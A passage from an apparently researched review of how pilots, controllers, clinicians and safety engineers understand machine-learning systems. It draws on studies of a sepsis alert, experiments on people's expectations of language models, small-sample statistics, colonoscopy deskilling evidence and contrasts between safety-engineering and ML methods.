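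In interviews for *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang, Storath and colleagues showed professional pilots two mock-ups of software for choosing an alternative airport when a passenger has a heart attack. One version ranked airports by criteria that the pilot had set, and the other drew attention to relevant facts. The pilots said they would not trust such a tool blindly, but they also rejected the idea of stopping mid-decision to weigh how far to trust it. If they behave this way in a real emergency, they will rely on whatever theory of the tool they formed beforehand.

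In the Turkish study *Havacılık sektöründe yapay zekâ*, Okan (2026) interviewed 28 pilots aged 49 to 65 for about 20 minutes each. When asked which AI applications their airline currently used, eight said they did not know and seven said there were none. Four mentioned crew and flight planning or operations. One pilot's list included automatic landing and electronic engine control, which airliners had long before modern machine learning.

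The seven who said "none" may have been thinking only of the cockpit. According to MSU Denver's *Future-proof*, a 2026 interview, airlines mostly use AI for behind-the-scenes jobs such as crew scheduling and maintenance planning.

Nineteen of the 28 pilots told Okan that they would trust AI during a flight, six said not completely and three said no. Fifteen could name no AI at their airline. Okan did not report how the two sets of answers matched up, but 19 and 15 add up to 34, so at least six pilots must have said they would trust AI without being able to name any at their airline. Their trust must have come from somewhere else, and some pilots' reasons suggest possible sources. One said AI was free of emotional pressure, and another that it was programmed with human intelligence.

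### Chatbots and driver assistance

Many professionals use chatbots at home or drive cars that can steer within a lane, so they could easily reason from these products to the systems at work. There is little evidence that they do. No published study seems to have asked pilots, controllers or clinicians directly whether they judge a system at work by ChatGPT or by their car. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* examined folk theories about semi-autonomous vehicles, but among ordinary drivers. Even basic interview evidence appears to be missing on how operators of power stations and chemical plants picture machine learning.

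The available evidence is indirect. In *From Pockets to Cockpits*, described in an AIhub article (2021), University of Melbourne researchers asked pilots about digital flight assistants. The title links the cockpit to the phone, but the study predates ChatGPT. More recently, AVweb's *Emirates Chief Says AI Won't Replace Pilots* paraphrased Tim Clark, the head of Emirates, as saying that his customers may never be ready to trust their lives to ChatGPT. Clark runs an airline and was talking about passengers, so his remark shows only that the chatbot has become a handy example of AI in the industry.

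Pilots' associations also use the vocabulary of chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper by the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, warns that AI systems may suggest "made-up solutions, so-called hallucinations" without making this clear to the user. The sentence before it contrasts a pilot's intuition with the "logical decision trees of AI systems". A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no conditions, so the phrase suggests rule-based software, whereas "hallucination" is mostly used for systems that generate text. The paper applies both descriptions to AI in general, although many machine-learning systems fit neither.

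If a nurse did apply the idea of hallucination to a sepsis model, she could look for the wrong kind of error. Anyone can discover that a chatbot has invented a reference by looking it up, but a wrong sepsis score looks just like a correct one. She might also expect the score to change if she ran the model again, as a chatbot's answer often does, but a fixed model will usually give the same result for the same data.

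Fluent language could instead lead a professional to overestimate a model. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine language models on realistic exchanges between controllers and pilots. The models often sounded like controllers without making correct decisions. Given a worked transcript, eight of the nine produced wording closer to a human controller's, but their scores from an automated judge did not improve. Among human controllers, correct phrasing probably goes along with competence, because the same training teaches both. A controller who tried one of these models for a few minutes could easily give it too much credit.

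### What other people say

Much of what professionals believe about a system comes from other people. The British controllers work in fixed teams called watches, whose members share a shift pattern and an operations room. One controller told Procter and Rouncefield that colleagues constantly watch each other, pick up shortcuts and talk about why they use them. Another said that different watches interpret information and use equipment in different ways. Controllers with the same software and formal training may therefore learn different theories of how the software works from their watches.

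This sharing lets controllers learn about a weakness without first being caught out by it. But colleagues also pass on mistakes. The Duke doctor told coworkers to trust Sepsis Watch because it was probably smarter than clinicians, a theory with no evidence to support it. Listeners can rarely tell whether a tip is based on hundreds of alerts or a single memorable case.

Managers and union leaders give pilots conflicting accounts. Clark said that an aircraft could be flown fully automatically, because "technology is right up there now", although he expected that somebody would always be on the flight deck. Ambrosi (2024), president of the Air Line Pilots Association, wrote in Fortune that the idea that planes largely fly themselves is a misconception, and called autopilot "simply a tool". Both were also arguing about jobs, since Clark thought that one-pilot aircraft might come eventually and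 Ambrosi was responding to manufacturers who want fewer pilots on the flight deck. One of the four pilots interviewed in 2021 had a view close to Clark's. He was sure that an aircraft could carry passengers without a pilot, but thought that people would refuse to board.

The position paper that ECA and IFALPA released on 12 December 2025 goes further than Ambrosi's article in telling pilots what to think of AI. It argues that a system should only offer options, that pilots must be able to override it, and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use. It also objects to regulators promoting trust as a "branding exercise" and says trust should follow from certification, training and an accurate understanding of a system's limits. Five weeks later, *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, 2026) presented the paper to readers of the magazine African Pilot as a warning from pilots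 that safety depends on human control. A pilot who reads only de Vos's article gets the conclusion without most of the reasoning. Nobody has measured whether either text changed what pilots believe.

Concern about jobs may also affect which accounts pilots find convincing. *Airline Pilots in the Age of AI* (Harvey, 2026), a global study supported by the same international federation, describes pilots as facing an "existential threat" from AI. Four of Okan's 28 pilots named job losses as a drawback, and five named fading skills and complacency, which matches the older belief that "skills erode". A pilot who thinks a system is meant to remove the co-pilot has a theory about its builders' motives, and may see an early failure as proof that they are hiding something.

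Clinicians often rely on institutions to judge AI systems for them. Most of those interviewed in the Netherlands said they lacked the expertise or resources to assess a system themselves, so they had to trust its developers, expert review boards or regulators. Their theory is, in effect, that somebody competent has already checked the system. This may be correct, but its value depends on how good the check was. One clinician complained that the European rules for medical devices cover privacy and reliability but include no real clinical validation. If that is right, a colleague who took approval as proof that a system benefits patients would be mistaken.

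Developers and journalists influence folk theories through the words they choose. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) points out that "learning" in machine learning is not much like human learning, and that such terms can mislead the public and even shape how experts see their own systems. It cites headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading", which reported results on particular tests. A model can do well on a test by using statistical shortcuts, without the broader skill the headline describes.

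Even a short introduction can change how people picture a system. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment in which 470 people watched either no video or one of three brief videos presenting language models as machines, as tools or as companions that could connect with users. The companion video affected which mental capacities people thought the models had. A vendor who introduces a product as a "teammate" might have a similar effect on hospital staff, although the study did not test professionals.

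### From one answer to the next

Users have to generalise from the evidence they have to new cases, whether that evidence comes from a prototype, a colleague or a few alerts. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants recruited online first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic.

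For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They generalised when two questions seemed related. A statistical model fitted to the survey predicted a 46 percent chance that someone would revise an estimate after seeing a wrong answer, and a 32 percent chance after a right one.

People's sense of which questions are related did not always match what the language models could do. Llama-2, for example, correctly worked out an economic quantity and then failed at basic arithmetic. People who had seen the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the arithmetic right.

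A more capable system can make more errors in practice if people misjudge which problems it will get wrong. The researchers give the example of two models that can both do all arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees that the first model can only do arithmetic will use it only for that. A user who sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all mathematics and get wrong answers to single-variable problems.

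The researchers then scored eight language models by how well people's expectations matched the models' performance. Each prediction earned *yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*) points, where *y* is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, *b* is the person's belief that it would be right, and *α* sets how heavily wrong answers count. An *α* of 1 suits someone who will use a model when they think it more likely right than wrong, while 99 suits someone who needs to be 99 percent sure, as a professional might when lives are at stake.

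With scores rescaled from 0 to 1, GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models at the lower threshold, with 0.569. At the 99 percent threshold it ranked last, with 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, ranked first with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can create false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences. That conclusion needs some caution because the gap at the 99 percent threshold is small and the beliefs came from the statistical model, not from people who had used each system. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

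In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that people make such mistakes because they assume that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI. They call this assumption human projection. Someone who assumes this will be very impressed when a system solves a hard problem and very disappointed when it fails an easy one.

Researchers gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 82 percent right and people 67 percent, but its success was unrelated to how hard the problems were for people. Other participants then predicted how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do. They expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard, though this effect was about half as strong as when they were predicting a person. Seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem lowered their expectations more than seeing it fail a hard one.

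Experience did not fully correct the assumption. In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans succeeded on 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66 percent of both, so the best policy was to choose the human for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. For 59 participants, the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers. Another 58 saw it presented as a neutral black box. At the end, 34 percent of the first group chose the AI for both kinds of problem and 55 percent chose the best policy. In the second group, the figures were 15 percent and 73 percent.

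This applies to the four pilots who pictured AI as a colleague. The test pilot rejected the prototype because it did not anticipate, as he could expect any competent co-pilot to do. That failure would suggest poor overall ability in a human, but it may be little guide to how well the same software monitors engines or calculates a route. It was still a good reason to reject an assistant whose job was to anticipate.

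Dreyfuss and Raux also ran an experiment with an AI chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which the chatbot's answer was useless. Some saw mistakes that a person might make, while others saw stranger ones. If a parent asked for the best brand of car seat, for example, advice on where to install it would be a humanlike mistake, and a recommendation for baby food would be a strange one. Other parents had rated the two sets of answers as equally useless. Yet only 39 percent of the participants who saw strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of those who saw humanlike ones. The chatbot was accurate overall, so its strange mistakes were a poor reason to avoid it.

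A physician may react the same way when a sepsis alert goes off for a patient who is obviously well. If a colleague made that mistake, the physician would reasonably doubt the colleague's judgement on harder cases too. The same inference holds for a sepsis model only if its errors on easy and hard cases are correlated, and the physician would need records of many patients to find that out.

The participants in these experiments were mostly laypeople. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found a related error in a laboratory experiment, where people overestimated how closely GPT-4o's choices would resemble human ones, but it did not study professionals either. Clinicians and pilots might do better because they see many cases from one field and often learn the outcome, or worse because their training gives them a strong sense of which cases ought to be easy.

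### What a handful of cases can show

Even someone who avoids these mistakes can be misled by chance. Suppose 38 percent of a system's alerts are correct, as with one real sepsis system, and each alert is independent. The number of correct alerts among a user's first five would vary as follows.

| Correct alerts among the first five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of users | 9 | 28 | 34 | 21 | 6 | 1 |

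If 62 percent of a system's alerts are false, about 9 percent of users who each see five alerts will see only false ones (0.62 to the power of 5), and about 7 percent will see at least four correct ones. In a hospital with 100 nurses, roughly nine would have reason to call the system useless and seven to call it excellent, although all of them had used the same software. If those 16 talk about it more than the rest, their colleagues will hear mainly the two extreme accounts.

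Five false alerts in a row are weaker evidence than they seem. A system whose alerts are correct 45 percent of the time would give one user in 20 such a run. The nurse can reasonably conclude that the alerts are usually wrong, but she cannot tell whether they are right 5 percent or 40 percent of the time.

Rare failures create the opposite problem, since most users of a system that fails once in 1,000 cases will see no failure in their first 200. Under the statistical rule of three, if nobody has seen a failure in *n* independent cases, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence.

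The rule comes from asking how high the failure rate *p* could be before a clean record became surprising. The chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 200 cases without a failure, the upper limit is therefore 3/200, or 1.5 percent, which is 15 times the rate in the example. To show with the same confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, a user would need about 3,000 cases without a failure. Fifteen colleagues with 200 cases each could reach that number together, but only if they recognised and reported every failure. Staff on another ward may discover a missed case of sepsis days later and not connect it with the software.

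The limit also applies only to the mix of cases users have seen. Suppose the system handled all 200 of a nurse's patients correctly, and four of them were on dialysis. The rule of three is too rough for four cases, but the exact calculation, 1 − 0.05^(1/4), gives an upper limit of 53 percent on the failure rate for dialysis patients, so her experience is compatible with a system that fails on half of them.

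## How accurate the theories of clinicians and pilots are

Theories built from so few cases could easily be wrong. They can misdescribe how a system works or mislead people about when its output will be wrong, and, as with the valve theory of the thermostat, one error does not imply the other.

For safety, predicting a system's errors matters more than understanding how it works. Beliefs about errors are also harder to check, because developers can explain how a system works, but judging its errors takes records of many cases and their outcomes.

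### What TREWS users believed

For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital in the northeastern United States. All had used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from their health record, for at least six months. The interviewers asked them, among other things, how they would describe the system to a coworker who had never used it.

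TREWS had replaced a rule-based alert that appeared whenever a patient met at least two criteria for widespread inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. The old alert often went off again after the diagnosis was clear. One physician called it "irritating" because it prompted staff to reorder a blood test every time they opened the chart. All 20 clinicians preferred TREWS, but none fully understood the machine learning behind it. Most could not say how its logic differed from the old alert's, and many credited the improvement only to the larger number of measurements it used. Others assumed that, like the old alert, it checked whether values had crossed set thresholds.

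In fact, the developers fitted TREWS to five years of records from three hospitals. It combines a patient's history and current condition into a single risk score, without fixed thresholds for individual measurements. It also distinguishes several forms of sepsis and accounts for other illnesses that can be mistaken for it, which reduces false alarms.

The "more measurements" theory is incomplete but could still help users, who might sensibly be wary of the score when staff had recorded few measurements. The threshold theory gets the mechanism wrong, but users may have had little reason to doubt it. After feedback from clinicians, the developers had set TREWS to hold back each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. Every alert therefore came with at least one abnormal finding, as the threshold theory predicts. The alert page also listed the patient's measurements and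 starred the most important ones. A star meant that replacing the value with the population average would have changed the predicted risk a lot, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the stars for criteria the patient had met.

The threshold theory would fail when a patient had abnormal values but no alert appeared. A nurse who believed it might think the software had broken, or that the values were less worrying than they looked.

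Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and produced 31,591 alerts. It flagged 82 percent of the patients who had sepsis. Clinicians evaluated 89 percent of the alerts, and 38 percent of those turned out to be sepsis. At other hospitals, fewer than 20 percent of patients flagged by rules like the old ones had sepsis. The clinicians were probably right that TREWS was more reliable, even though they could not explain why. Nobody could compare the two systems directly, because the hospital had no records of the old alerts.

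Henry and colleagues argue that this limited understanding did not substantially hinder use. The clinicians said that knowing the logic behind a particular alert would not change their decisions. They had come to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different kinds of patients, hearing colleagues endorse it and reading about its validation. The 89 percent evaluation rate supports the argument, since users of most such systems respond to between 6 and 45 percent of alerts.

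But clinicians can use a system incorrectly. A physician who wrongly dismisses an alert has still evaluated it. To show that understanding made no difference to patients, researchers would have to compare clinicians with better and worse theories on the cases that TREWS got wrong. The interviews did not include this comparison, and they do not show whether the clinicians knew how often TREWS missed sepsis.

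The study also covers one system at one hospital, and the interviewees had used it for six months and agreed to talk. The deployment team had met staff and adjusted the system to their requests, which is unusual. Henry and Saria, two of its authors, had helped develop the sepsis score on which TREWS builds, and the authors' affiliations include a company, Bayesian Health. The interviews are good evidence that clinicians will use a system they misunderstand if it works better than the one before, but weak evidence that the misunderstanding is harmless.

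### What knowledge tests find

Factual tests given to many people could show how common these gaps are, but researchers seldom use them. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (2025), a systematic review, found 76 studies that assessed what physicians and other participants knew about AI. Ten scored answers to factual questions, and the other 66 used participants' ratings of their own knowledge.

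Clinicians' ratings of their own understanding can change quickly. Leonard, Lyttle and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and knowledge of machine learning for paediatric related decision support*, surveyed one senior clinician at each of 65 emergency departments in the United Kingdom and Ireland. At first, 32 percent said they understood deep learning, which is machine learning that uses many-layered networks. After they watched a three-and-a-half-minute video, 57 percent said they did. A video that short can explain the term, but it can hardly teach anyone to supervise a system.

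Comparisons between groups are also hard to interpret. In *Artificial intelligence and ChatGPT literacy among surgical healthcare professionals* (2026), 44 percent of medical students agreed that they had a basic understanding of how AI works, compared with 34 percent of consultants and specialists. The students may have known more or just been more confident.

In *Quantifying the AI readiness gap*, Malone, Callens and colleagues (2026) tested people's knowledge of AI in radiotherapy. Nine specialists wrote 55 multiple-choice questions and, after three rounds of voting and revision, kept 22. Between September and November 2025, 528 people completed all 22 online.

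| Profession | People who finished | Median score | Correct answers out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical physicists | 306 | 72.7% | 16 |
| Radiation oncologists | 89 | 54.5% | 12 |
| Radiation therapists | 80 | 40.9% | 9 |

The remaining 53 had other roles, such as engineering and nursing. The ranking fits the professions' work, since physicists test and approve new equipment, therapists operate it, and oncologists are clinically responsible. Years of experience made no measurable difference.

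Oncologists and therapists did best on questions about clinical data, such as bias and data drift, in which changes in patients or clinical practice make a model less accurate, but did badly on questions about how developers train models. All the professions scored poorly on "supervised learning", which means fitting a model to examples that people have labelled, even though oncologists and therapists draw the outlines of tumours and organs that serve as those labels. These two groups seem to know more about why a model might fail than about how it works, and knowing why it might fail is more useful for checking its output.

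The test is a limited measure of oversight because it covered AI in general. A high scorer might still miss a bad outline produced by the software in their own department. The respondents were volunteers, probably with more interest in AI than their colleagues, and 41 percent of the oncologists who started did not finish, so typical scores in these professions could well be lower. Respondents who rated their knowledge higher tended to score higher, although some who rated it as "none" or "basic" scored near the top.

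Before any onboarding, the Dutch radiologists studied by Ewals and colleagues also showed only partial understanding of a lung-nodule system, scoring 5.7 out of 11 on a test about it. None of these scores can be generalized to pilots or air traffic controllers, whose training and equipment are different. Sarter and Woods found serious gaps in pilots' knowledge of the flight management system, but that system is rule-based and does not use machine learning.

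### "It learns from my corrections"

According to Henry and colleagues, clinicians valued TREWS partly because it could learn from past interactions. A stronger version of this belief is that every correction improves the next output.

Whether that is true depends on the system. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, distinguish locked systems, whose parameters the developers fix before release, from adaptive ones, which keep changing as new data arrive. They wrote that regulators had until then approved only locked systems for medicine. With a locked system, dismissing an alert has no effect on the next one. The users of TREWS may have been partly right, because its developers describe it as learning from clinicians' behaviour over time, though they do not explain how quickly or whether a single dismissal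 has any effect.

The belief that software learns from its users matters most when they predict its errors. For example, a nurse who repeatedly dismisses false alarms for patients with lung disease may start to trust those alerts after a few months because she thinks the software has learned from her. If the model is locked, the alerts will be wrong as often as before.

With an adaptive system she would have the opposite problem, because her knowledge of its weaknesses could go out of date without any announcement. Hatherley and Sparrow add that copies at different hospitals can diverge until they give different outputs for the same data, so a tip from a colleague elsewhere might not apply.

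Chatbots may make the belief more convincing because they can apply a correction for the rest of a conversation, even though it does not change the underlying model.

### One accuracy figure for everyone

The eight clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) were generally aware that a tool may be more accurate for some groups of patients than for others. One emergency physician who used TREWS wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study were similar to the physician's own. Radiotherapy staff did well on questions about bias. By contrast, one of the AI experts interviewed in the Netherlands thought that most doctors assume a model's accuracy score applies to all their patients.

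The belief is false. A model that is right for 855 of 900 patients under 80 and 45 of 100 patients over 80 would be 90 percent accurate overall but wrong about most of the older patients.

Even a model that works equally well everywhere will have different shares of correct alerts on different wards. Suppose a sepsis model catches 82 percent of cases and wrongly flags 7 percent of patients without sepsis. The share of its alerts that are correct is

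0.82*p* / (0.82*p* + 0.07(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the proportion of patients who have sepsis. If 5 percent of patients have it, about 38 percent of alerts are correct. On a ward where only 1 percent have it, the figure falls to about 11 percent. A nurse who moves between these wards might conclude that the software has got worse, when only the patients have changed.

Clinicians may correctly believe that a model's accuracy varies and still have no way to find out where a particular model is weak. In *Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging* (2025), about 80 percent of 19 clinicians said they did not know how to analyse a model's errors.

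### Confidence scores

In the radiotherapy test, most oncologists and therapists chose answers that treated an AI prediction as a certainty instead of a likelihood. Malone and colleagues warn that this could lead to automation bias, though they did not observe anyone using an AI system.

A more careful user might take a confidence score as the probability that the output is right. This is correct only if the score is well calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of the cases scored at 80 percent turn out as predicted. Calibration can fail when a model is used on a new group of patients. Ewals and colleagues had to rescale the output of their lung-nodule model because the proportion of malignant cases had changed.

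Their display also shows that the word "confidence" can mislead. A nodule labelled malignant with high confidence had a 38 percent chance of being malignant, while one labelled benign with low confidence had a 94 percent chance of being benign. Each confidence level was relative to other labels of the same kind, so the levels of malignant and benign labels could not be compared. The screen gave the percentages as well as a small bar graph, but a radiologist who glanced only at the bars could trust the less reliable label more, though the study does not establish whether any did.

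### AI as a colleague

The four pilots interviewed by Zhang, Liu and Hußmann spoke of AI as a single, human-like agent. TREWS users made a milder form of the same comparison, describing their system as a "second pair of eyes".

The theory that a machine-learning system works like a human colleague is wrong for most systems in hospitals and cockpits, which do one task each. It is less far-fetched for general-purpose language models, since a single model can discuss a diagnosis, summarise a record and carry out a series of instructions, but the model's errors still differ from a human colleague's.

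Calling TREWS "a second pair of eyes" is misleading because the software works from the health record, which the same nurses and physicians fill in, whereas a colleague would examine the patient independently. If nobody has ordered a test or noted a change, the software is likely to miss what the staff missed.

### Context and objectivity

Several TREWS users stressed what they could learn at the bedside. An emergency physician said, "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see." This theory of the error boundary is accurate, and it implies that the physician should rely less on the score when the important sign is visible in the patient but missing from the record.

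The broader claim that AI cannot use context is false. It was false even of TREWS, which took a patient's history and other illnesses into account, and it is now badly out of date because current models can interpret clinical notes, images and speech. A physician who still believes it might override a recommendation in the belief that the software had no record of a patient's dialysis, when the dialysis was mentioned in the notes it had processed. It is safer to ask what information a particular system receives and whether anyone has entered it.

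Some professionals believe that AI is more objective than people. Two of the eight clinicians in *Clinicians' Voice* said that it could help by being more objective, and one of Okan's pilots said it was free of emotional pressure. A model does not get tired or frightened, but it can reproduce the effects of human decisions in its data. Hatherley and Sparrow describe a model that rated patients with pneumonia as low-risk if they also had asthma. Fewer of these patients had died because hospitals had treated them more intensively, so giving them less care based on the rating would have been dangerous. A clinician who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous would spot this error immediately, but believing that AI is objective would give them no reason to suspect it.

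Another participant in *Clinicians' Voice* thought that hospitals should start with simple models and use black-box ones only where necessary. This belief has some support for structured data, such as tables of laboratory results. Advocates of simple models point out that decision trees and similar methods often do about as well as complex ones on such data. The same may not be true for scans or free text.

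### Does relying on automation erode skill?

The A320 trainees' belief that "skills erode" is also common in medicine. One TREWS user said that many people will "stop assessing" once a tool tells them what to do. In *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ten of 14 nurses expressed distrust of AI or concern about depending on it too much. *Clinicians' Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI* (Hudson, Phan and Randall, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of mental-health clinicians and found worries about overreliance. These are opinions, but researchers have measured the effect in colonoscopy.

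Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021. The AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, so that staff could get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

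The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the proportion of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower. The rate fell at all four centres. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so the doctors seem to have missed mainly less dangerous growths.

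The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done without AI. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each inspection, but the researchers had no data on inspection times. Rates fell most at the centres where they were initially highest, perhaps partly because those rates had been high by chance and then returned to normal. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

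Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors were reallocating their skills, in a letter that shares the title of the study it discusses, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. If software reliably points out polyps, a doctor may scan each image less closely and concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to remove. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the ability to work without AI. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried that doctors who wait for the software's markings will miss the lesions it does not mark. In their reply, the Polish researchers who ran the study called their work hypothesis-generating. They also cited a 2016 study of airline pilots as evidence that heavy automation had weakened manual flying skills.

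Two other studies found no decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues with more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Detection without AI did not fall, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the study covered only one centre, its team included developers of the AI, and skill gained from three years of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. The editorial also misreports the Polish result as a decline "especially among less experienced endoscopists", although every doctor in that study was experienced.

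Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The Norwegian measure was the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the rows below show trends, but their levels are not comparable.

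| Detection rate (%) | Before AI | AI period, AI off | AI period, AI on | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4 | 22.4 | 25.3 | not measured |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3 | not measured | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9 | not measured | 39.5 | 36.3 |

In Norway, neither group's rate after the removal of AI differed significantly from its starting rate, although the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 percentage points. These doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline could be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped.

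Reviewers have not settled the matter. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) calls the evidence inconsistent. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) found direct evidence only in the Polish study, but it missed the Norwegian trial published four months earlier.

The belief that automation erodes skill therefore has some support, though the evidence is stronger that performance can decline than that pilots and clinicians are right about the cause. Pilots usually blame lack of practice. That explanation does not fit the Polish doctors well, because they performed almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction and had an average of more than 27 years' experience. A lapse of attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI become less focused and less motivated without it, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved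 less when the software was on.

The difference affects the remedy. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, which should help if doctors are losing an ability. The Polish doctors already worked without AI on many days, but their detection rate on those days still fell.

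## How engineers and safety specialists understand machine learning

An engineer or certifier who misunderstands machine learning software can write the mistake into a requirement, a test or an approval, and it then affects every hospital or aircraft that uses the system. Such a mistake can reach more people than a physician's misunderstanding of a sepsis alert, which may lead the physician to mishandle one patient.

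Engineers and safety specialists know more about software than most nurses or pilots do, but few have trained in both safety and machine learning. Safety engineers learned their methods on software whose rules people write by hand, while machine-learning developers know how to fit a model but may never have had to show that an aircraft or a ventilator is safe. The 2025 National Academies report found minimal interaction between the two communities, so each can hold a folk theory about the other's subject.

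### Requirements or examples

Safety engineers traditionally follow a sequence called the V-model. They list the ways a system could hurt someone, judge how likely and how severe each one is, and write requirements to reduce the risk to a tolerable level. They divide these requirements among the components. Once the components are built, the engineers test each one, and then the whole system, against the requirements. Under this model, every behaviour can be traced to a requirement, and every failure to a broken component or a wrong requirement.

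A machine-learning developer starts from examples. During training, an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the model to reduce its errors on those examples. The developer then measures accuracy on held-out data, which was not used in training. If accuracy is too low, the developer usually adds more data. Developers can often estimate how much they need, because accuracy tends to rise with the amount of data along a fairly regular curve.

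Safety engineers can defend their approach with results. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who took one flight a day could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. The V-model also exposes mistakes early, when they are cheap to fix.

Developers can reply that some tasks have no written requirements, since nobody knows how to specify, for example, which arrangements of pixels contain a car. According to the National Academies, deep learning cut the error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from 26 percent to less than 3 percent. Earlier methods had depended on features that engineers designed by hand. Written requirements can also be wrong or incomplete. When the flight computer that Sarter and Woods studied surprised its crews, it was mostly following its specification.

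### Where the pictures conflict

Training examples serve as the specification for a learned component. The National Academies committee points out that this specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. The committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A safety engineer would find no requirement to ignore the background, because nobody thought to write one. A developer would see high accuracy as long as the bears in the test photographs also stood in snow.

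The two groups also weigh errors differently. Training normally reduces the average error, so a model can improve overall by doing better on common cases and worse on rare ones. In safety engineering, a rare error may matter most, because risk depends on how bad the harm is as well as how often it happens.

The National Academies summary gives the best accuracy on ImageNet as 97.0 percent and a common target for a safety-critical system as an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, George Pappas, the committee's chair, says that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent. The committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot, on their own, close the gap between current accuracy and the safety-critical target.

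The conclusion is reasonable, but the numbers are not directly comparable. The 97.0 percent, which comes from a 2019 paper, is a share of photographs, whereas aviation usually states its one-in-a-billion target as failures per flight hour. A camera system that classifies 30 images a second makes 108,000 classifications an hour, and at 97 percent accuracy it would get more than 3,000 of them wrong. An engineer cannot tell from the accuracy figure whether most of these errors would be harmless because the next image would correct them, or whether several hundred in a row would be the same missed pedestrian.

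The committee proposes designing a system that stays safe when the learned component is wrong, for example by adding other sensors. If six components each make an error in 3 percent of cases, and their errors are independent, all six will be wrong together in 0.03⁶ of cases, or about seven in 10 billion, which meets the target. But six cameras in the same fog will tend to miss the same pedestrian, and so will six models trained on the same photographs. The committee therefore suggests radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), because they can work when a camera does not.

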